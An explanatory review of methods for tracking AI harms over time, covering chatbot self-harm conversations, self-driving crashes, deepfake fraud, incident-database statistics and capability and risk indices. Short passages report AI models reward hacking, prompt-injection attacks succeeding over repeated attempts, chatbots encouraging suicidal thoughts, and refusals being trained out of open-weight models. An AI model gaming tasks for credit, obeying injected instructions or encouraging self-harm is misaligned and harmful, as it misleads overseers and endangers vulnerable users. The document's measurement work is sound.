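The form resembles one that doctors use to frame questions about treatments. Its main benefit is that the analyst must choose a denominator before seeing the trend. A question can be too narrow, however. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance will return few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or suicide attempts. The analyst may then want to widen the question.

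Next, the analyst estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the best of four kinds of evidence:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports that US law requires for self-driving cars |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Numbers of chatbot users and a company's data on their conversations |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error (recommended, but not yet done) |
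| 4 | Abstain | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms |

The overall confidence is that of the weaker estimate. Analysts abstain if the experts cannot agree or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom.

Incident databases mostly serve as a lower bound on the true harm, though composite records can set that bound too high. A language model searches the databases for matches. On two test questions, it agreed with the human raters slightly better than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.69 against 0.56 for injuries from self-driving vehicles and 0.81 against 0.68 for chatbots. MIT's severity pilot lacked this fair comparison, but the test involved only three or four people per question.

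The facial-recognition case shows why abstaining is necessary. The model found six matching AIID records for 2022 and six for 2024. It estimated that they covered 6 wrongful arrests in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union, which compiles such cases, had documented two in each year. So the trend is either flat or steeply rising, depending on the source. Nobody has a full count of state and local police searches either. Mengesha and colleagues leave the question unclassified, so a legislator can at least see what data to ask for.

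If both trends are clear enough, they place the harm in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | *Mitigating*: keep monitoring | *Escalating*: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | *Receding*: continue as before | *Concentrating*: protect those still affected |

An app would be Concentrating if most people had abandoned it but it was doing more and more damage to its remaining users. Its incident count might well be falling even as that damage grew.

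### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example concerns conversations in which people in the United States turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The aim is to estimate the number of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 in which the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. No complete data exist, so the estimate combines several sources.

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of visits to the main chatbot sites fell from roughly 75% to 60%. This gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
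2. **Exposure.** In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every week, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** OpenAI also published data on how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues estimate 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
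4. **Harm rate.** The rate fell from 2.4/4 = 0.60 to 4/12 = 0.33, a little over half its earlier level.

(The paper prints the last comparison upside down, as 3/1.7, but the result it gives, 0.55, is about right.)

Exposure tripled and the harm rate fell, so the trajectory is Mitigating, with medium confidence.

The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by OpenAI's percentage of bad responses. Dividing harm by exposure gives that percentage back, so the user numbers affect the result only by determining how much each month counts in the 2025 average. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes entirely from OpenAI's data about its own models.

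The main assumption is that OpenAI's figures hold for every chatbot. By May 2026, Google had published no such figures for Gemini, the second-largest. Companion apps such as Character.AI have far fewer users, but they are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users say. If all chatbots had started at 60%, ChatGPT had accounted for 60% of conversations in 2025, and no other chatbot had improved, the overall rate would still have fallen, but only to 0.44, and total harm would have been 5.3 million. The direction is therefore fairly robust for chatbots as a whole, but it is weak evidence about teenagers on companion apps, who account for many of the best-known deaths.

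Other assumptions affect the totals more than the trend. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it describes as "challenging", so they probably did better in ordinary ones, and 4 million is probably too high. The estimate also applies the 60% figure to early 2024, for which OpenAI published no figure. Someone who has several such conversations in a week is counted once, and a long conversation can be counted in several weeks.

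AIID's individual cases also happened to triple, from two in 2024 to six in 2025. If the estimates are right, exposure tripled, the harm rate fell to 55% of its earlier level, and the share of bad conversations that became records rose 1.8-fold, from about 0.8 to 1.5 per million, which together account for the increase. Six cases are too few for this calculation, and they became news because someone was harmed, not because a chatbot answered badly. But someone who saw only the count would have concluded that chatbots had become three times as dangerous, even though the estimated harm rate fell.

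### Where the 58.6% comes from

Because the estimates are rough, Mengesha and colleagues also simulate how errors in them would change the classification. The analyst chooses an uncertainty factor for each estimate by judgement, here 2 for both harm figures and 1.5 for both exposure figures. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. The simulation repeatedly draws all four values at random from log-normal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale) and classifies each draw. A draw counts as Unclassifiable if either trend changes by less than about 5%.

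Exposure rises in almost every draw, because a factor of 1.5 is too small to undo a tripling. The change in the harm rate is less certain. On the logarithmic scale it is ln(0.33/0.60) = −0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.58. The harm rate therefore falls by more than 5% in about 82% of draws, rises by more than 5% in about 14%, and stays within 5% in the other 4%. Under the rule in the main text, these draws should be classified as Mitigating, Escalating and Unclassifiable, respectively.

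The published result is 58.6% Mitigating, 9.8% Escalating and 31.6% Unclassifiable. The difference comes from a "directional-confidence adjustment", which the paper explains only in an appendix. For each trend, the analyst takes the difference between the share of draws in which it rises and the share in which it falls. This is almost 1 for exposure and about 0.69 for the harm rate. Their product, 0.69, becomes the combined weight of the four trajectories, and the remaining 0.31 goes to Unclassifiable. Mitigating and Escalating split the 0.69 in their original proportions, which gives 0.69 × 82/96 = 0.59 and 0.69 × 14/96 = 0.10.

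The adjustment is sensible because it shows when the direction of a harm rate is uncertain. If the rate rose in 51% of draws and fell in 49%, the unadjusted result would give two trajectories about half the weight each and put almost nothing under Unclassifiable, while the adjusted result would be 98% Unclassifiable. But most readers will take the adjusted figure of 58.6% as the chance that exposure rose while the harm rate fell. Given the assumptions, that chance is 82%. Publishing both numbers would be clearer.

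The decimals in both numbers mean little, because the uncertainty factors are guesses. With a factor of 3 for harm instead of 2, Mitigating would drop to about 39% after the adjustment, behind Unclassifiable at 49%. However, the simulation overstates the uncertainty in one respect. It draws harm and exposure independently, but the harm estimate comes from the exposure estimate, so an error in the number of users would raise or lower both and leave the rate unchanged.

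### A case with better data

Self-driving cars are an easier case because US law has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The federal road safety regulator recorded 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving only property damage.

The miles driven are harder to establish. An industry association publishes totals, but its reporting periods don't match calendar years and its figures end in May 2025. Mengesha and colleagues extended them using milestones from Waymo, the largest operator, which passed 100 million autonomous miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. They estimate that the industry drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By those estimates, the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 incidents per million miles. In the simulation, Mitigating has a weight of 91%.

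The extension depends on Waymo's share of the industry. Waymo had driven about 49% of all miles by May 2025 but accounted for 68% of the crash reports, and the researchers averaged the estimates from the two figures. Using 68% alone gives about 137 million miles in 2025 and a rate of 7.5, while using 49% alone gives 234 million miles and a rate of 4.4. Both rates are well below 9.4, so this result is much firmer than the one for chatbots. It does not show that the cars drive better, since companies may also have added easier routes.

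### Why deliberate attacks resist the method

Exposure to accidents grows with ordinary use, which some company usually counts, if only for billing. For attacks, the most important denominator is the total number of attempts, which is unknown because attackers publish no figures and many failed attacks go unnoticed or unreported.

Mengesha and colleagues examined whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms lead to data breaches more often than before. In its yearly breach reports, Verizon counted 117 breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next. Over the same period, its total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, including hundreds at firms of unknown size. Almost every recorded incident at a large firm was a successful breach, probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally. No source separates attacks that used AI from other attacks.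 The researchers abstained from judging either harm or exposure.

Whether deepfake investment scams look like a rising risk depends on the choice of denominator. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of American adults a scammer could reach online barely changed, at about 249 million, so complaints per adult rose by about half. Scam attempts probably grew faster than complaints, which would mean that a smaller share of attempts succeeded. A regulator might want either rate, but the second can't be calculated because nobody has counted the attempts.

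The reporting rate is also uncertain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a consumer organization. If that share had risen to 7.2%, that increase alone would account for the whole rise in complaints.

The simulation also mishandles stable denominators. The written definition of Escalating includes harms whose rate is rising while exposure stays flat, but the simulation treats flat exposure as Unclassifiable. If the number of people online stayed the same and three times as many of them lost money to deepfakes, the simulation would return almost 100% Unclassifiable, even though this worrying trend meets the definition of Escalating.

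Unlike drivers, who do not set out to crash, attackers intend harm and adapt to defences. If banks learn to stop one kind of fraud, criminals switch to another bank or another trick, so the harm rate can fall in one place while exposure rises elsewhere.

### "Mitigating" with more people harmed

The trajectories describe the harm rate and exposure, and total harm is their product. In the chatbot case, three times the exposure at 0.55 times the rate produces about 1.7 times the harm, or 1.6 million more bad conversations in a year. Mengesha and colleagues make this point and advise readers to check the underlying estimates as well as the label. They add that a Concentrating harm at a high level may be more urgent than an Escalating one at a low level.

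The category's name is still unfortunate because it suggests that safeguards are working, which is also the paper's interpretation. A harm rate can fall without any safeguards. If a chatbot used mostly by lonely people becomes popular with everyone else, harm per user will drop even if the lonely users are no better off. The harm rate is what a developer needs when choosing between two models, but a crisis line deciding how many counsellors to hire needs the total amount of harm.

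AI systems may also cause more harm in total, yet less than would have occurred without them. If self-driving cars replace human drivers who would have crashed more often, crashes by self-driving cars can rise while the total number of crashes falls. A full analysis would subtract the harm avoided, but neither case study does this.

Yearly totals can hide a reversal within the year. On the paper's assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%) and roughly 150,000 by July 2025. After newer models arrived, the figure fell to about 29,000 by December (243 million × 0.15% × 8%), slightly below where it had started despite seven times as many users. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period. Comparing the last two quarters of 2025 would have shown total harm falling by about two thirds,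 even though the annual figures show 2025 as worse than 2024.

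## Can statistical methods detect a change in risk?

Time-series methods use every monthly count and estimate when the pattern changed, unlike the yearly comparisons of Mengesha and colleagues. Abraham and colleagues tried a range of these methods on AIID's records of self-driving vehicles and deepfakes. They first corrected the counts for late reports, exposure and media attention, then searched the corrected series for changes.

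### Correcting the counts

An incident database shows too few incidents for the latest months because some haven't been added yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections and correct for it with *nowcasting*, which uses past reporting delays to estimate how many recent cases are still missing. Suppose 40% of a month's incidents are normally in the database by the end of that month. If it holds 6 October incidents on 31 October, the estimate for October is 6 / 0.4 = 15.

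*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* describes the data as a triangle, because all the later reports are in for days long past but only one day's worth is in for yesterday. Nowcasting estimates the missing reports. It assumes that delays still follow their old pattern, as *Mathematical methods for baselinenowcast* makes clear. A new reporting law or an editor clearing a backlog would break that assumption. The correction can also be large. Abraham and colleagues multiply the latest month's deepfake count by up to five, so one extra incident can add up to five to the estimate. Health agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish nowcasts, but according to *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, most surveillance still shows uncorrected data or leaves out the latest period.

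The second correction divides the counts by exposure. For vehicles, Abraham and colleagues have California mileage from December 2020 to November 2024. AIID lists 39 incidents for those four years, or 1.67 per million miles, although some happened outside California. The rate fell by about 1.1 per million miles over the period, which would be a big improvement, but chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time.

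The third correction is for public attention. A regression estimates the expected number of incidents in a month from the number of Google searches on the subject, and the analyst subtracts that estimate from the actual count. For deepfakes, a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.12).

Even a precise estimate would be hard to use, because harm also causes searches. When fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, people looked up deepfakes because of a real incident. Removing every change in reports that tracks searches therefore removes some of the real harm too. The link between attention and reporting can also weaken over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an incident index for insurers, warns that individual incidents may get less coverage as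 AI becomes routine.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had a better measure of attention for the Loss of Control Observatory, because their incidents and the surrounding discussion came from the same platform. Their incident count grew by about 47% a month. After they controlled for the daily number of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, growth was still roughly 27% a month, so the volume of discussion explains only part of the rise.

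### Finding the moment of change

*Change-point detection* divides a series into periods, each with its own average. Suppose a database records 2, 1, 2, 1, 6, 5, 6 and 5 incidents in eight consecutive months. With one average for all eight months (3.5), the squared differences between the counts and the average add up to 34. With one average for the first four months (1.5) and another for the last four (5.5), the squared differences add up to 2.

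Adding enough breaks can always reduce that sum to zero, if necessary by giving every month its own average, so the method adds a penalty for each break. With a penalty of 3, it accepts the first break, which reduces the sum by 32, and rejects a second, which could reduce it by at most 2. With a penalty of 40, it would find no breaks. The number of breaks therefore depends on the penalty the analyst chooses. Abraham and colleagues use PELT, an algorithm that quickly finds the set of breaks that minimizes the sum plus the penalties.

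A *hidden-state model* suits a series that moves back and forth between levels. It assumes that each month belongs to an unobserved state, such as "calm" or "elevated", and that each state has a typical number of incidents and some chance of being followed by another state. Suppose incidents occur independently within a month, calm months average one incident, elevated months average five, and a calm month has a 10% chance of being followed by an elevated one. If last month was calm and this month has 3 incidents, the probability that the state has changed is 20%. With 4 incidents, it is 56%. Unlike a change-point, this result comes with a probability, and it can be updated with data from later months.

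### The six phases

Abraham and colleagues want to turn such results into labels that a policymaker can use. They borrow the idea from epidemics, when governments had to act on incomplete case counts, and propose six phases for any type of AI incident:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody noticed one |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
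| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have visibly reduced their rate and severity |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work |

The first two phases might need only monitoring, while rapid expansion and the unmitigated endemic phase would justify an immediate investigation. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working.

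The definitions are sensible, but the rule that assigns the phases is much cruder. It uses two numbers, the level of incidents relative to the series' average and the slope over three months. For vehicles, a single incident after two months with none is enough for "rapid expansion" under the published rule. "Endemic mitigated" and "endemic unmitigated" differ only in the level of incidents, so a harm can count as mitigated without any evidence that someone acted to reduce it.

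### Testing the phases on self-driving vehicles

Abraham and colleagues took AIID's 75 vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and checked the later part of the series against California's mandatory collision reports. These reports are due within ten days, whether or not a journalist hears of the crash.

The two series barely move together, with a correlation of 0.123 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Late news coverage doesn't explain the weak correlation, because shifting the AIID series by up to six months in either direction raises it to 0.199 at most, which is not statistically significant.

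The phases agree little better. The researchers applied the rule to each series separately, and the labels matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa, here in its simple form that treats all disagreements alike, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of the disagreement was inevitable. The paper counts 85 months of overlap, although the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. AIID had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the labels could not match in those 46. Agreement was still poor in the other 39 months, where the labels matched 13 times and chance alone would have produced about 8 matches.

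Change-point detection found five breaks in California's data and three in AIID's. Two of them coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024, but these matches are weak evidence. All six distinct break dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests the algorithm considered only every fifth month. With so few possible dates, three breaks placed at random would match at least two of California's five roughly one time in four. The researchers had also tuned the penalty for vehicles so that the breaks lined up with known events.

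The hidden-state model failed because the data had too few distinct values. AIID's monthly vehicle counts range only from 0 to 4, and more than half are 0. The model describes each state with a bell curve, and these curves narrowed to spikes on single numbers, so the states did little more than relabel the monthly counts. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept six states to match their six phases.

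The methods work better on better data. In October 2023 Cruise, then one of the main operators in California, suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and the same algorithm dated a break to within three months of the suspension. In AIID, the measured risk rose slightly after the suspension, even though Cruise's cars were off the road. The researchers attribute the rise to a burst of media coverage.

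The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIID, which also includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas under human supervision. But for most other AI harms, an analyst would have only data like AIID's, and no equivalent of the collision reports with which to find the error.

### Did deepfakes change in March 2022?

The second case, deepfakes, has no official count to check the result against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by GitHub stars on eight deepfake projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They report that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed elevated for 43 months. They say the rise coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion.

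The tools that are supposed to explain the break appeared 14 and 17 months after it. Roop's GitHub repository dates from 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's from 17 August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The paper's own appendix describes Roop as the tool behind a viral explosion in 2023.

The date of the break also depends on the settings:

| Analysis | Start of the high-risk period |
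|---|---|
| Main result (24-month half-life, penalty of 3) | March 2022 |
| Half-life of 6 or 12 months | About February 2022 |
| Half-life of 24 months, in the check on half-lives | About September 2021 |
| Main analysis with a penalty of 1 | January 2023 |

The first and third rows use the same half-life and the same penalty, yet their dates differ by six months. Abraham and colleagues correctly note that every version shows a low period followed by a higher one. But that change is visible without an algorithm, because the number of incidents in AIID rose from fewer than one a month before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards.

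"Elevated risk" is also a misleading description of the signal the algorithm searched. The signal was the gap between each month's incident count and a regression's prediction from GitHub stars, Google searches and a smooth curve over time, so a high value means only that a month had more incidents than predicted. The curve can absorb a steady acceleration, so the signal could stay flat while deepfakes became steadily more dangerous. The signal also uses logarithms, and most months before 2022 had no incidents. Since zero has no logarithm, the low values in those years partly depend on what number replaced the zeros.

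The exposure measure is also biased, because it uses only the eight projects that were most popular on GitHub in December 2025. It omits any tool that was widely used in 2018 but has since disappeared, which makes early exposure look smaller than it was.

The phase labels are unstable with these inputs. The main text labels the period since March 2022 "endemic unmitigated", but under the six-phase rule it is "endemic mitigated". With the lower penalty, February to September 2025 becomes "rare mitigated", although AIID recorded 13.2 incidents a month in those months, the highest rate of any period. A regulator relying on these labels could get contradictory advice.

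The paper's finding on policy is even less secure. It attributes a large, statistically significant fall in deepfake risk to an August 2020 change in TikTok's rules. AIID was then recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the three months on either side of the change would contain about two in total. The same test shows an equally large rise coinciding with Facebook's December 2019 launch of a contest to build deepfake detectors, and both results look like noise.

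### Should experts declare the phase?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no statistical pipeline of this kind can determine the phase on its own. They propose that panels of experts declare the phase, as public health officials do, with the statistics as one input. The vehicle test supports their conclusion about statistical pipelines well, at least for data as sparse as AIID's. The evidence that experts would do better is much weaker.

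The researchers relied on their own reading of AIID. They set aside the Tesla incidents and identified three turning points for California: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival (marked by a crash in June 2022), and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They say this recovers two of the most important breaks in the state's data. But the breaks nearest to Cruise's arrival and exit are in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months earlier, and Waymo's first incident falls outside the comparison period.

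The test was not blinded. The readers had the collision data and knew the industry's history, so they almost certainly noticed Cruise's departure. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, and therefore that the number of miles driven determines the number of incidents. An expert who assumes this would attribute a real decline in safety to a change in miles driven. The paper acknowledges that its reading identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

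In a fair test, researchers would give several panels the AIID records for a less familiar technology, and only some panels would also get the statistical results. Each panel would declare phases without seeing the official data, and the researchers would compare the declarations with that data and with each other. For a famous case such as self-driving cars, the panels could declare the current phase, and the researchers could check a year later whether they were right.

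Experts are still needed because they know things that the counts don't include, such as whether anyone can take a system out of use. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, regulators knew which company to call, and Uber suspended its tests. But nobody can withdraw deepfake software that thousands of people have already copied. Knowing this helps people choose a response in any phase.

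People also take such declarations seriously, even when they are informal. In 2026 a post on AIID's blog stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". A panel should therefore publish its reasons and any dissent along with the label, and "we can't tell" should be one of the labels it can choose.

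### Comparing products when nobody knows the exposure

Drug regulators rarely know how many people take a medicine, so they can't calculate how often it causes a side effect. They use *disproportionality analysis* instead, which asks whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same calculation would work for AI products. Suppose a regulator has received 860 reports, each about a different incident:

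| | Self-harm | Other harms | Total | Share self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 12 | 48 | 60 | 20% |
| All other products | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is the first share divided by the second:

(12 / 60) / (40 / 800) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

Self-harm is four times as common among reports on this chatbot as among reports on the rest. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 7.2. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* applies a common rule to heart and kidney drugs. The rule requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. Here it is about 22, so the chatbot would easily meet these criteria.

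The method's great advantage is that neither the number of users nor the overall reporting rate has to be known. As *Retrofitting Vector Representations of Adverse Event Reporting Data to Structured Knowledge* (2020) explains, a drug that attracts more reports of every kind keeps the same ratio. But the ratio can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with self-harm caused by the chatbot:

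| What changes | Chatbot | Other products | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 60 | 40 of 800 | 4.0 |
| Reports on the chatbot double for every kind of harm | 24 of 120 | 40 of 800 | 4.0 |
| A lawsuit prompts 12 more reports of old self-harm cases | 24 of 72 | 40 of 800 | 6.7 |
| The developer fixes three quarters of the other faults | 12 of 24 | 40 of 800 | 10.0 |
| Another product adds 100 self-harm reports | 12 of 60 | 140 of 900 | 1.3 |

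The lawsuit is an example of *notoriety bias*, one of several reporting biases listed in *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025). In the fourth row, the chatbot has become safer, but its ratio has risen to 10. In the last row, a worse product in the comparison group has hidden the signal completely, which is called masking. Removing that product would bring the signal back.

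A companion chatbot may have a high ratio compared with all AI products only because people discuss their feelings with it and not with a tool that writes code. Comparing it with other companion chatbots would be fairer, but the ratio would stay near 1 if they all became more dangerous together. The method can pick out an unusual product, but it can't measure a harm rate, prove a cause or detect a rise across the whole industry.

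Screening many combinations of product and harm also produces false signals, a problem that *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) raises for drugs. Checking 50 products for 20 kinds of harm means testing 1,000 ratios. If none of the products were unusual, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 50 ratios, and someone would have to look into each one.

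Nobody seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incidents. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues described AI incident analysis in general as nascent. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) takes a similar approach, with a framework for identifying systemic harms from individual reports. News databases would be a difficult place to start because many of their records don't name a product.

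Medical devices may be more promising, since US regulators already collect reports on them by product. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices, but the vast majority were about two products, a system that identifies microbes and an app that reads blood glucose. An analyst would have to calculate the ratios with and without those two, because otherwise every other device would look unusual only because it fails in a different way.

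## How are evaluation results combined into an index?

Evaluation results have a denominator, which incident counts usually lack, but two results are comparable only if the testers ran the same test in the same way. Combining results into an index also requires a common scale and a rule for weighing what a model can do against how well its safeguards work.

### What has to match

*Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a benchmark score as a function of the model, its settings, the scoring method and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Two scores are therefore comparable only if testers used the same model version, tools, prompt and number of attempts, and let the model use a similar amount of computation for reasoning. According to the guide, small changes to these inputs would probably reorder the top five on most benchmarks.

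A model's score can change greatly depending on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. A model that solves a task 60% of the time will pass 99% of the time if one success in five attempts is enough, but 8% of the time if all five must succeed. Testers use both rules.

The number of attempts matters just as much in safety tests. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results from prompt injection tests that gave attackers up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded within that limit 94.3% of the time against the weakest model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance was about 17%, so a test with a single attempt would have made the model look much safer.

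*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios and found that how much they cheated depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

The simplest method is to rescale each score between a floor and a ceiling. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has a floor of 25%, the score from random guessing. Understanding AI reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4, which are 25% and 82% of the way from the floor to 100%. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the real ceiling is about 93%, and GPT-4's score is 90% of the way from the floor to that ceiling. Rescaling still treats a point gained on an easy benchmark as equal to a point gained on a hard one.

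Ranking the models on each benchmark and averaging the ranks avoids that problem but discards the distances between scores. The order of two models can also depend on which others are on the list. Suppose A beats B on two benchmarks and B beats A on a third, which gives A the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If two new models come last on the first two benchmarks but land between B and A on the third, A's average rank worsens to 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67. B then overtakes A although neither model's scores have changed.

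*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. The research organization Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. The model's expected score on a benchmark is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

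C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 88% on the first and 27% on the second. By the formula, its capability is 20 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 30 points harder. If the first has a difficulty of 120, the second has a difficulty of 150. Two other models can then be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. If one scores 73% on the first benchmark, its capability is put at 130. If the other scores 27% on the second, its capability is put at 140, so it is the more capable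 model despite its much lower score.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and gives each model a 90% interval. The slopes differ a lot. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the approach to look for sudden accelerations in capability. A single benchmark would be too short-lived to show them.

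The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it is meaningless to say that one model's ECI is 10% higher than another's. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data, like severity scores, are only ordinal, so a small increase in score may make a very large difference in real use or hardly any. A more complex statistical model doesn't solve this problem.

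A worse flaw for risk monitoring is that a single number can hide a model's strength in one field. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their specialty. A model that was excellent at virology and poor at everything else would score low, even though a biosecurity team would want to know about it first. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute shows results for cyber skills at four levels of task difficulty, from novice to expert, instead of combining them into an index.

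### Concordia AI's Risk Index

A capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker model with none, so a risk index has to include both capability and safeguards. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in China, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and combines them into a Risk Index for each domain. In biology, for example, the capability benchmarks include troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and the safety benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful questions. The assessment of loss of control includes a benchmark of honesty.

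Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. Because this measure is a record high, one careless release can raise it, and it cannot fall even if every later model is safer. The same report found consistently low indices for the GPT and Claude families.

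How such an index ranks models depends on the rule for combining the scores. Take two invented models, with "unsafety" defined as 100 minus the safety score:

| | Model A | Model B | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80 | 40 | |
| Safety | 90 | 60 | |
| Unsafety | 10 | 40 | |
| Capability × unsafety / 100 | 8 | 16 | B |
| Average of capability and unsafety | 45 | 40 | A |
| Product with safeguards removed | 80 | 40 | A |
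| Average with safeguards removed | 90 | 70 | A |

For misuse, multiplying the capability and compliance scores makes more sense than averaging them. A model that knows nothing about weapons can't help anyone build one, even if it never refuses a request. The product correctly gives it a risk of 0, while the average would give it 50.

But the product accounts for only one attempt at each request, and an attacker can ask again. Suppose a safety score of 90 means that the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and each try is independent. Over ten tries, an attacker has a 65% chance of getting past A's safeguards at least once and a 99% chance of getting past B's. With these figures as the unsafety scores, the product is 52 for A and 40 for B, so A is again more dangerous. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows that a ranking can depend on the number of attempts assumed.

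The rows with safeguards removed matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can train the refusals away. Concordia found that these models' safety scores were generally comparable to those of proprietary models. Those scores describe the models as released, so they give some reassurance about careless users but very little about determined ones. An index should therefore also show results for downloadable models with safeguards off.

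The rule also determines how large a change looks. If A's safety score dropped from 90 to 80, the product would double, from 8 to 16, while the average would rise by 11%, from 45 to 50. So a headline reporting a 50% rise in a risk index is hard to interpret without the formula.

Concordia also lists the models on what it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier, which needs no formula. A model is on this list if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. In the example, both A and B would be on it. Most of the models on the list in 2025 were reasoning models, which had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores. A safety institute can use the list to decide which models to examine, but not to determine which one is worst.

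### Tracking one behaviour, or grading a company

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks and reports them separately. The one that attracted the most attention measures *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a loophole to get credit for a task without doing it. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two of Google's newer models came first on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding less than 3% of the time. A company choosing an agent to read its incoming email could not have learned this from a combined score.

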